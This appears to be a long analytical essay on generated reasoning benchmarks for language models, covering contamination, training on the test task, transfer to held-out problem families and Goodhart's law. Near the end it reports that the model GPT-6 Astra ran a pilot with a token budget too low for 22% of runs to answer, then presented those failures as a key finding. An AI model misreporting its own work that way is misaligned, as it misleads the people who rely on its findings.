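Open models appeared to learn from harder examples but not from easier ones. Yi-34b scored 0.60 on list searching when the examples were at the question's own level, but only 0.05 when they were one level easier. Such a small change probably didn't decide whether the model understood how to search a list. With the easier examples, 91% of its answers were unreadable, compared with 30% with the others, so most of the drop occurred because the model didn't produce a usable answer.

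The easier examples were also paired with harder questions. An example can be five levels easier than the question only if the question is at level 6 or above, so that comparison excludes questions in the lower half of the scale.

### Leaked questions and practised tasks

Contamination can mislead researchers about the effect of training as well as a model's ability. Several groups had reported that Qwen2.5 models got better at mathematics even when training rewarded random or wrong answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the models had already seen the test questions.

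Wu and colleagues showed models the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed more than half of the questions word for word, while a Llama model of similar size completed only a few percent. On a newer set of questions, Qwen completed none. They then wrote a program to generate arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On those problems, only training with correct rewards produced steady gains.

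This is a good argument for generated questions. It also casts doubt on some of the evidence about transfer, because researchers often train a Qwen model on puzzles and then use MATH-500 to test whether its mathematics has improved. Any improvement may come partly from the model getting better at retrieving what it already contained.

A developer can gain an advantage without any leaked questions by training a model on questions like those in a benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied this effect in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They gave dozens of older and newer models the same extra training on such questions before testing them on two standard benchmarks. Most of the newer models' lead over older models trained with similar computing power then disappeared.

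The same could happen with a colouring benchmark. If one developer trains on graph problems and another doesn't, the first developer's model will probably score higher, even if the two models would be equally good after the same practice. A problem generator does make it easy to give every model that practice.

### Larger instances from the same generator

Reinforcement learning gives a model much more room to specialise than *NPHardEval*'s fine-tuning did, because the model can try many approaches and keep whatever earns the reward. The model might also learn something more general. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that how far the gains extend is still debated. The least demanding test of how far they extend is to use the same generator to produce larger instances.

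*SATURN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained two models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on satisfiability formulas with five variables and a planted solution. It then tested them at ten harder settings, with five to eight variables and 20 to 40 clauses. The share of formulas solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 10.1% to 24.2% for the smaller model and from 36.1% to 64.2% for the larger.

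Some of the harder settings, however, produce formulas that are easy to solve by guessing. In one, each formula has 40 clauses of six literals. A random assignment has a 1 in 64 chance of failing each clause, so it satisfies the whole formula about half the time. Averaged over the ten settings, three random guesses per formula would solve roughly a third of the formulas.

The smaller model was still below that level after training, and may have learned mainly to finish its work and give an answer. The larger model's 64.2% is well above guessing, so it must have learned to search or check better on formulas somewhat larger than those it was trained on.

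*NP-Engine* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used ten NP-hard problems, including colouring, clique, knapsack and the travelling salesman problem. The later *Forge* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adds more comparisons but reports exactly the same scores for its main model, so the two papers count as one result. The same generators produced the training and test instances, but the test instances were larger. For example, routes had 10 to 45 cities in training and 45 to 55 in the test.

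Training raised the share of valid answers from 29.6% to 93.1%, compared with 91.5% for OpenAI's o3. But a valid answer to an optimisation problem can be a very poor one. Any order of the cities is a valid route, a single node is a valid clique, and giving every node its own colour is a valid colouring. Li and colleagues also score the quality of each answer by comparing it with one from a conventional heuristic program, and give invalid answers zero. Dividing the overall quality score by the share of valid answers roughly shows how good the valid answers were.

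| Problems | Valid answers | Quality of valid answers, relative to the heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Clique, independent set, colouring | 11% → 90% | 28% → 31% |
| Meeting scheduling | 40% → 85% | 50% → 51% |
| Splitting a graph in half | 67% → 99% | 51% → 54% |
| Subset sum, set cover, knapsack | 27% → 94% | 57% → 84% |
| Travelling salesman, Hamiltonian cycle | 4% → 98% | 29% → 29% |

In four of the five groups, the model learned to give many more valid answers, but the quality of those answers hardly improved. This comparison of quality isn't exact, since the few valid answers before training may have been to easier instances. In a separate run trained only on the travelling salesman problem, every test route was valid, but the model showed little sign of having learned a method for finding short routes, since its routes were typically more than three times as long as the heuristic's.

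The exceptions are subset sum, set cover and knapsack, where the model's valid answers improved a great deal on instances larger than those it was trained on. So the model probably did learn something about choosing items well.

Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions had nearly the opposite effect. Only 56.8% of the fine-tuned model's answers were valid, but the valid ones averaged about 76% of the heuristic's quality, compared with 50% after reinforcement learning. A benchmark that only counts valid answers would rank the two methods differently from one that measures the quality of those answers.

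Practice on easy problems does not always help with hard ones. *POPE* (2026) compares a model trained on 256 hard problems with one trained on the same problems plus 256 easy ones. The model trained on the mixture improved faster at first but eventually solved fewer of the hard problems.

### Problem families kept out of training

A held-out family is a problem family that researchers leave out of training and use only for testing. It is a more demanding test than larger instances of the trained families, since methods that work on one family may be useless on another.

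In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 environments, each with its own generator and verifier. The environments cover sorting, integration, Sudoku, Hamiltonian paths and many tasks adapted from programming contests. The models had to work out the answers without running code. Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 random environments, with 50 questions from each, and trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others.

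Training on more environments raised accuracy on held-out environments for all four models. A single environment, such as sorting lists, can already generate unlimited questions, so this is direct evidence that training on new instances of one problem helps less with other problems than training on a wider range.

The training adjusted the difficulty separately in each environment, starting with the easiest questions and moving up a level whenever the model got at least 90% right. After 400 steps, the highest level reached ranged from 0, where the models hadn't yet mastered the easiest questions, to 12.

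The 50 unseen environments were selected at random, so some may closely resemble environments used in training. Two families can have different names but be almost the same problem. For example, the nodes left out of a vertex cover always form an independent set, because any edge between two of them would be uncovered. A model trained to find large independent sets has therefore practised finding small vertex covers. The environments also share their builders' conventions for writing questions and answers. A stricter split would keep closely related families on the same side and include held-out problems written by someone else.

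In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) report smaller experiments with a library of more than 100 generators. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several tasks from one category and tested it on another task from that category.

| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 5.0% | 16.7% |
| Algorithms | 52.3% | 59.7% |
| Arithmetic | 89.7% | 96.0% |
| Cognition | 40.3% | 42.3% |
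| Games | 0.0% | 3.3% |

All five scores rose, but each test had only 50 problems, run three times, so the smaller gains could easily be chance.

Transfer between categories was often larger. After training on algorithmic tasks, the model's algebra score rose from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on logic raised its score on graph problems from 19.8% to 28.9%. Other combinations had no effect or slightly lowered scores. Training on either algebra or games lowered the score on ARC-style pattern puzzles by about two points.

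Stojanovski and colleagues take this as strong evidence that reasoning skills carry over between domains. They may be right, but a model that almost never solves a geometry problem may be formatting its answers incorrectly, and any training that rewards the correct format could fix that. A control model trained only to format its answers correctly would show how much of the gain comes from formatting.

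Training on several families can also damage performance on others. In *MindTopo* (2026), researchers used five kinds of spatial puzzle, including mazes and knots. They trained five models, each with a different kind left out, and tested them on three further tasks. Scores on three-dimensional mazes stayed close to the 18.4% achieved before training. On another task, scores fell from 19.6% to 6.5% or less for every trained model tested. On the third, they went from 0.1% to between zero and 8.4%. *MindTopo* concludes that transfer depends on the task and that training on several environments does not guarantee it.

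A similar failure occurred outside puzzles. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind via Reinforcement Learning*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained small models on questions about what characters in a story know or believe. The models got much better at questions like those in training, but the gains did not carry over to a benchmark that tested the same ability with differently constructed questions. Longer training further raised scores on the familiar kinds of question, while scores on the other kinds stayed level or fell. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the models had learned statistical patterns in the training sets.

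This result is a useful warning for graph benchmarks, although stories about beliefs are very different from graph colouring. Both benchmarks were supposed to measure the same thing, and only comparing them exposed the problem.

### Gains on unrelated benchmarks

Researchers also test whether training on generated problems improves scores on existing benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. The table gives the change in score in percentage points, averaged over several benchmarks except in the last two rows. The sets of benchmarks differ, so the rows are not a ranking.

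| Training | Starting model | Gain | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten NP-hard problems, by Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | +3.2 | Mathematics only: +3.5 |
| Satisfiability, by Liu and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +1.7 | Logic puzzles: +0.7 |
| Satisfiability, by Liu and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +4.8 | Fine-tuning on mathematics: +1.5 |
| 400 environments, by Zeng and colleagues | ProRL-1.5B-v2 | +3.4 | More of its original training: +0.5 |
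| Generated mathematics, by Stojanovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | +9.7 on MATH | None |
| Generated mathematics, by Stojanovski and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | +1.1 on MATH | None |

Most of the gains are small, and some amount to only a few questions. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 50.0% to 48.3%, a difference of one question out of 60. The smaller model's score rose from 21.6% to 28.3%, a difference of four questions. A third round of training lowered the smaller model's overall average from 48.2% to 46.9%, although the larger model continued to improve.

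In *Forge*, training on mathematics alone did slightly better than training on the ten NP-hard problems, and combining the two did best, with a gain of 3.8 points. Training on the travelling salesman problem alone gave a gain of 2.5 points, and training on three problems gave 2.6. Li and colleagues conclude that the variety of tasks drives generalisation. But going from one problem to ten added only 0.7 points, so training on a single problem apparently gives most of the benefit.

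Better formatting and closer attention to instructions may explain part of the gains. The largest of the five, 6.1 points, was on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. The training reward also included a bonus for the right format. The gain of 4.1 points on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond amounts to eight more correct answers out of 198. Fine-tuning on the stronger model's solutions instead lowered the average by 12 points, so training on these problems can also reduce scores substantially.

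The two results on MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 comes, are consistent with contamination. The same kind of training helped Qwen far more than Llama, and Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models could recite many of the questions. But Qwen may instead have had more mathematical skill for the training to bring out. A benchmark newer than both models could help decide between these explanations.

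Zeng and colleagues made the best comparison, starting with a model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 hours of processor time on its original training data. Training on their environments added 3.4 points in about 1,100 hours, while continuing the original training added 0.5 points in 3,600 hours. Because the model had already stopped improving on the original data, this may show only that new material helps.

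In a second experiment, which addresses that objection, training another model on the environments beat training it on DeepMath-103K, a large set of mathematics problems, by about two points after the same number of steps. Some of the environments involve calculus and other mathematics, so not all of this transfer is between unrelated tasks. But DeepMath-103K is entirely mathematics, and most of the benchmarks were mathematical too, so the advantage is hard to attribute to subject matter.

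*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) separates the training problems from the test problems more cleanly. A 7-billion-parameter model received further training only on constraint puzzles, with no mathematics. The share of very hard olympiad problems that it solved in at least one of 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. This is a large gain, but a problem counts as solved even if 31 attempts fail, so the result doesn't show that the model solves these problems reliably. The gain also reflects both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

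### Which gains would show a general method

General algorithmic understanding of colouring requires a procedure that works on graphs from any source. Success on larger graphs from the training generator is necessary but not sufficient, because a shortcut can keep working as the graphs grow, as it does for large planted cliques.

None of the main results from these five training projects includes a test on the same problem with graphs from a different source, although such a test would take little effort to run. For example, someone could train a model on one program's random graphs, then test it on rings, grids, and graphs built from maps and exam timetables. If the test graphs were no harder for a conventional solver than the training graphs, a drop in accuracy would suggest that the model had specialised in the training graphs.

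Held-out families test a broader ability, which is working out a method from a problem's definition. A model that can do this for vertex cover, without having practised it or any close relative, has more than a stock of procedures. The held-out results from Zeng and colleagues come closest to showing this ability. Practice on many problems helped the models with new ones, but the average accuracy isn't enough to tell whether they devised a sound method or just became more careful and persistent. To find out, a tester would have to check whether accuracy on individual held-out families holds up as the instances grow and the generator changes.

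Gains on unrelated benchmarks are the weakest evidence of algorithmic understanding, even when they are real and useful. Answering a chemistry question doesn't require a graph-colouring algorithm, so if training on graph colouring improves a model's chemistry answers, it has probably improved general habits such as checking each step and going back after a mistake. A model can acquire those habits and still rely on a shortcut whenever it colours a graph.

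## Using these benchmarks as one measure among several

In their impact statement for NPPC, Yang and colleagues warn that developers could optimise a model for the benchmark, by fitting its patterns or exploiting artifacts, without improving its reasoning in the real world. They want NPPC to be one component of a wider evaluation, "not a singular optimization target". They also discourage training that raises the score at the expense of general ability, robustness or safety, and don't regard a high score as evidence of general intelligence.

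Elsewhere in the same appendix, they write that progress on NPPC reliably indicates progress on practical tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the warning, because if developers can raise a score without improving real-world reasoning, the score is a reliable indicator only as long as nobody tries to do that.

### When a score becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. He was writing about British monetary policy, but people now apply his observation, known as Goodhart's law, to any measure that becomes a target.

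Suppose each unit of computing a developer spends on varied reasoning tasks raises a model's general ability and its score on a graph benchmark by 0.2 points each. A unit spent on graphs from the benchmark's own generator raises the score by 0.6 points but general ability by only 0.05. The table compares three developers.

| Developer | Units on varied tasks | Units on the benchmark's graphs | Gain in score | Gain in ability |
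|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 24 | 18.5 |
| B | 180 | 20 | 48 | 37 |
| C | 10 | 90 | 56 | 6.5 |

B has twice A's budget and divides it in the same proportions, so B gains exactly twice as much in both columns. Comparing only A and B would suggest that the score predicts ability perfectly. C has the same budget as A but uses most of it on the benchmark's graphs, and has the largest gain in score and the smallest gain in ability.

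The damage depends on how well the narrow practice transfers. If each unit of that practice also added 0.2 points to general ability, C would end up as capable as if it had trained only on varied tasks. Goodhart's law doesn't imply that every target is harmful, and experiments have to measure how much the practice transfers. In the training projects described earlier, most gains on outside benchmarks were only a few points.

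### What nine models can show

Yang and colleagues compared NPPC scores with three other measures to check whether NPPC reflects wider ability. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, LMArena ranks chatbots by people's votes between pairs of answers, and MMLU has exam questions on many subjects. A correlation of 1 means the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Each measure lacks a score for one of the ten models, so each correlation covers nine. The ranges in the table come from a standard approximation for samples of this size.

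| Compared with | Correlation with NPPC | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 0.80 | 0.29 to 0.96 |
| LMArena | 0.82 | 0.35 to 0.96 |
| MMLU | 0.55 | −0.18 to 0.89 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that NPPC captures complex reasoning and reflects practical usefulness. They suggest that the link with MMLU is weaker, and not statistically significant, because MMLU emphasizes factual knowledge more. But the three ranges overlap too much to show that NPPC is more closely linked to GPQA than to MMLU.

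A single model can also change the correlation considerably. DeepSeek-R1-32B scored 0.17 on NPPC, below GPT-4o's 0.24, but it beat GPT-4o on GPQA by 62.1% to 49.0%. Leaving out DeepSeek-R1-32B raises the correlation between NPPC and GPQA from 0.80 to 0.92. Its low NPPC score may partly reflect a tight token limit, which it quickly approached on 3-SAT.

A bigger problem is that the models differ in general strength. DeepSeek-R1 is better than GPT-4o at most things that involve reasoning, so it will score higher on almost any sensible test. GPQA and LMArena have little in common, yet their scores correlate at about 0.71 across the eight models that have both. Differences in general strength could also explain much of NPPC's correlation with each of them.

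These correlations describe models like those of developers A and B, and can't predict what happens when a developer behaves like C. On a straight line fitted to the nine models, GPQA scores rise by about 4 points for every 0.1 on NPPC. If a developer trained GPT-4o on NPPC's generators until it matched DeepSeek-R1's 0.62, the line would predict a gain of about 15 points on GPQA. When Li and colleagues trained a smaller model on ten NP-hard problems, its share of valid answers rose by more than 60 points, while its GPQA score rose by 4.1. Their problems and scoring differ from NPPC's, so this isn't a direct test of the line, but it shows that a large gain on NP-hard problems can come with a much smaller gain on GPQA.

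A direct test would train several copies of one model on NPPC's problem families, each for a different length of time. If their scores on other benchmarks rose in step with their NPPC scores, NPPC would still be a good indicator even when models are trained on its problems.

### Benchmark scores and graded work

A test's validity is how well its scores support the conclusions people draw from them. A benchmark can have poor validity before anyone trains for it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviews other organisations' benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a recent round of reviews, the group graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and didn't have enough information to judge four others.

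A particular weakness of generated benchmarks is that models may find shortcuts that inflate their scores when questions come from very similar templates, as Liu, An and colleagues (2026) point out in *General365*. They built a benchmark of 365 varied problems and 1,095 variants that need only school-level knowledge. The best of 26 models, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 62.8%. The researchers contrast this with near-perfect scores in mathematics and physics, and conclude that models' reasoning depends heavily on the domain.

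The contrast arises partly because the benchmark excludes problems that top models solved easily. Differences between problem types within the benchmark are more informative. Gemini 3 Pro scored 67% on problems that require trial and backtracking, which is what a satisfiability benchmark mostly tests. It scored 56% on problems with misleading information or rules that defy common sense, and 51% on problems about choosing the best strategy. Practice at searching for a graph colouring wouldn't necessarily help with the last two types.

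Another way to check validity is to give models real work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October 2026 trial in which six models did 11 tasks of the kind that Epoch AI's staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. The evaluators graded the results by the standard they apply to employees, where 100% means a model could take over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65% each.

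The two models were also close on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, also roughly tied on the index, but they were further apart on Epoch's work tasks in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, and that none of the six models tested met the employee standard.

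A near tie on the index therefore accompanied equal results in October and a large gap in November. The October trial had very few tasks, and the November one may have too, so a handful of tasks could account for much of the gap. The gap also isn't evidence that OpenAI trained for benchmarks, because a single index can hide different strengths. Lee's breakdown shows GPT-6 Astra setting a record in mathematics while trailing Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

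Other tests of practical work don't produce the same ranking. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in 11 fields including chip design, finance and law, although they call the model bad at software engineering. An employer choosing a model would have to look at the tasks closest to its own.

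Scores also depend on what counts as success. GPT-5.5 came first on MathConstraint with tools, at 81%. In the Remote Labor Index, people compare a model's freelance projects with a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that GPT-5.5's work was at least as good in only 6.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% for Fable 5. Many of those projects involve video, architecture or 3D design, so the low figure doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 reasons poorly. But it does show that a high score on constraint puzzles reveals little about whether a client would accept the model's work.

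Hong and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating real tasks takes more work than running most benchmarks. It also relies on human judgement, whereas a verifier is fast and consistent. A generated benchmark is therefore useful for tracking one kind of ability closely, even if it can't replace graded work.

### The case for a shared target

A shared benchmark can speed up research. A small group can use it to show that a new method works, and everyone else can see which methods to copy. SAT solvers improved in this way. Since 2002, developers have competed on the same sets of formulas, and the chance to win has been a strong incentive to build faster solvers. But the organisers take formulas from many sources, including industry, and choose them after developers have submitted their solvers, so it is risky to tune a solver to one kind of formula.

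Yang and colleagues imagine a similar contest for language models, in which NPPC generates harder instances as reinforcement learning improves the models. The harder instances would prevent saturation, but the contest would also need new generators, because a shortcut can keep working as the graphs grow.

Training on these families may also be worthwhile in itself. Zeng and colleagues' models got better at unseen problems after training on many others, and NPPC's warning doesn't rule out such training. But the developer can't use the families it trained the model on to test whether the model can solve new problems.

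NPPC's 25 families could be split into perhaps 20 for training and five for testing. Clique, independent set and vertex cover would have to stay on the same side of the split, because a solution to one translates directly into a solution to the others. So would partition and subset sum, since partition is a special case of subset sum.

### Advice for evaluators and developers

Most precautions against overfitting require more testing, so their cost depends on the price of a test. One run of NPPC cost Yang and colleagues between $10.31 for GPT-4o-mini and $522.48 for o3-mini. Testing all eight models they accessed online cost about $1,450. Each model answered about 10,800 questions (12 problems, with ten levels each and 90 questions per level), so even o3-mini cost about five cents per question.

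Drawing a new, private seed for each round is one of the easiest precautions, and it keeps the exact questions out of training data. But outsiders can't check the questions in advance. To show that the seed didn't change, a tester can publish its cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, before the test and reveal the seed afterwards. The seed has to be long and random, because anyone could identify a number like 42 by hashing small numbers until one matched. Each seed can be used for only one round, because testing a company's online model sends the company the questions. Comparing new models with old ones then means retesting the old ones on the new questions.

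New seeds don't help against a model that has specialised in one generator, so evaluators also need held-out problem families and, for the familiar problems, instances from other sources. Somebody has to write and maintain these, and keeping them secret prevents outsiders from finding faults in the verifiers. MathConstraint's suspicious colouring results show that such faults can matter. One compromise is to have a second team check the secret families and to publish them once they are retired.

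Evaluators should also run simple methods on the same questions and report their scores alongside the models'. For NPPC, these could include random answers, the pure-literal rule for 3-SAT, and choosing the nodes with the most edges for clique. If a ten-line program solves 90% of a level, a model's score of 85% on that level is not evidence of sophisticated reasoning. Running these methods takes very little computing power, but thinking of good shortcuts takes expertise, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

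Reworded questions and pairs of easy and hard problems can reveal whether a model depends on familiar phrasing or uses the wrong method, but they are among the more expensive precautions. Testing every question in four wordings would raise the cost of testing o3-mini to about $2,090, and people would need to check that each rewording still describes the same problem.

Small effects also take many questions to detect. Suppose a neutral rewording makes a model newly fail 10% of the questions and solve another 5% that it had failed before, for a net loss of 5 percentage points. With 90 pairs of questions, a standard test would detect that loss only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 460 pairs.

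Results are more useful as a curve of accuracy against problem size, or against the ratio of clauses to variables, than as a single average, because an average depends on which difficulty levels the builders included. A model that averages 0.62 over ten levels would average 0.48 if the builders added three levels that it always failed. However, a curve needs enough questions at every point and is harder to summarize in a headline.

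An evaluator who can't test all ten levels could look for the level where accuracy falls below 50%. Starting in the middle and halving the remaining range each time means testing at most four levels. This works only if accuracy keeps falling as the levels get harder, and it doesn't show whether the drop is gradual or sudden. The impact statement suggests adaptive testing to reduce costs and energy use.

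Every curve should come with the token limit, the tools allowed, the time limit for programs, and the share of answers that were cut off. Otherwise a reader may mistake a limit for a lack of ability. GPT-6 Astra made this mistake in Epoch AI's October trial. Hong and colleagues report that it ran a pilot experiment on other models with a token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities.

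Stating the token limits adds no expense, but testing several can be expensive. About 93% of o3-mini's bill was for the 111 million tokens it wrote, so a higher limit could raise the cost almost in proportion if the model used all the extra tokens. Running the test both with and without tools also roughly doubles the work.

Developers should disclose whether they trained on the same problem families, which generators they used, and whether benchmark scores influenced their choices. Choosing a model by its score can inflate the result even if the developer never trained on similar questions. Suppose a developer saves 20 versions of a model during training, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and tests each on a different set of 90 questions. The best would score about 60% by luck. Retesting that version on questions generated with a new seed would remove this advantage, but would not remove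 any advantage the model gained by specialising in the benchmark's kinds of graphs.

Companies may resist disclosure because training data is commercially sensitive, and outsiders can seldom verify what companies disclose. But a list of problem families and generators would reveal much less than the data itself. For models that outsiders can fine-tune, evaluators can instead give every model the same practice before the test, as Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt did. This makes the comparison fairer without relying on disclosure, but it requires a training run for each model and measures how well the models perform after practice, not how well they handle an unfamiliar problem.
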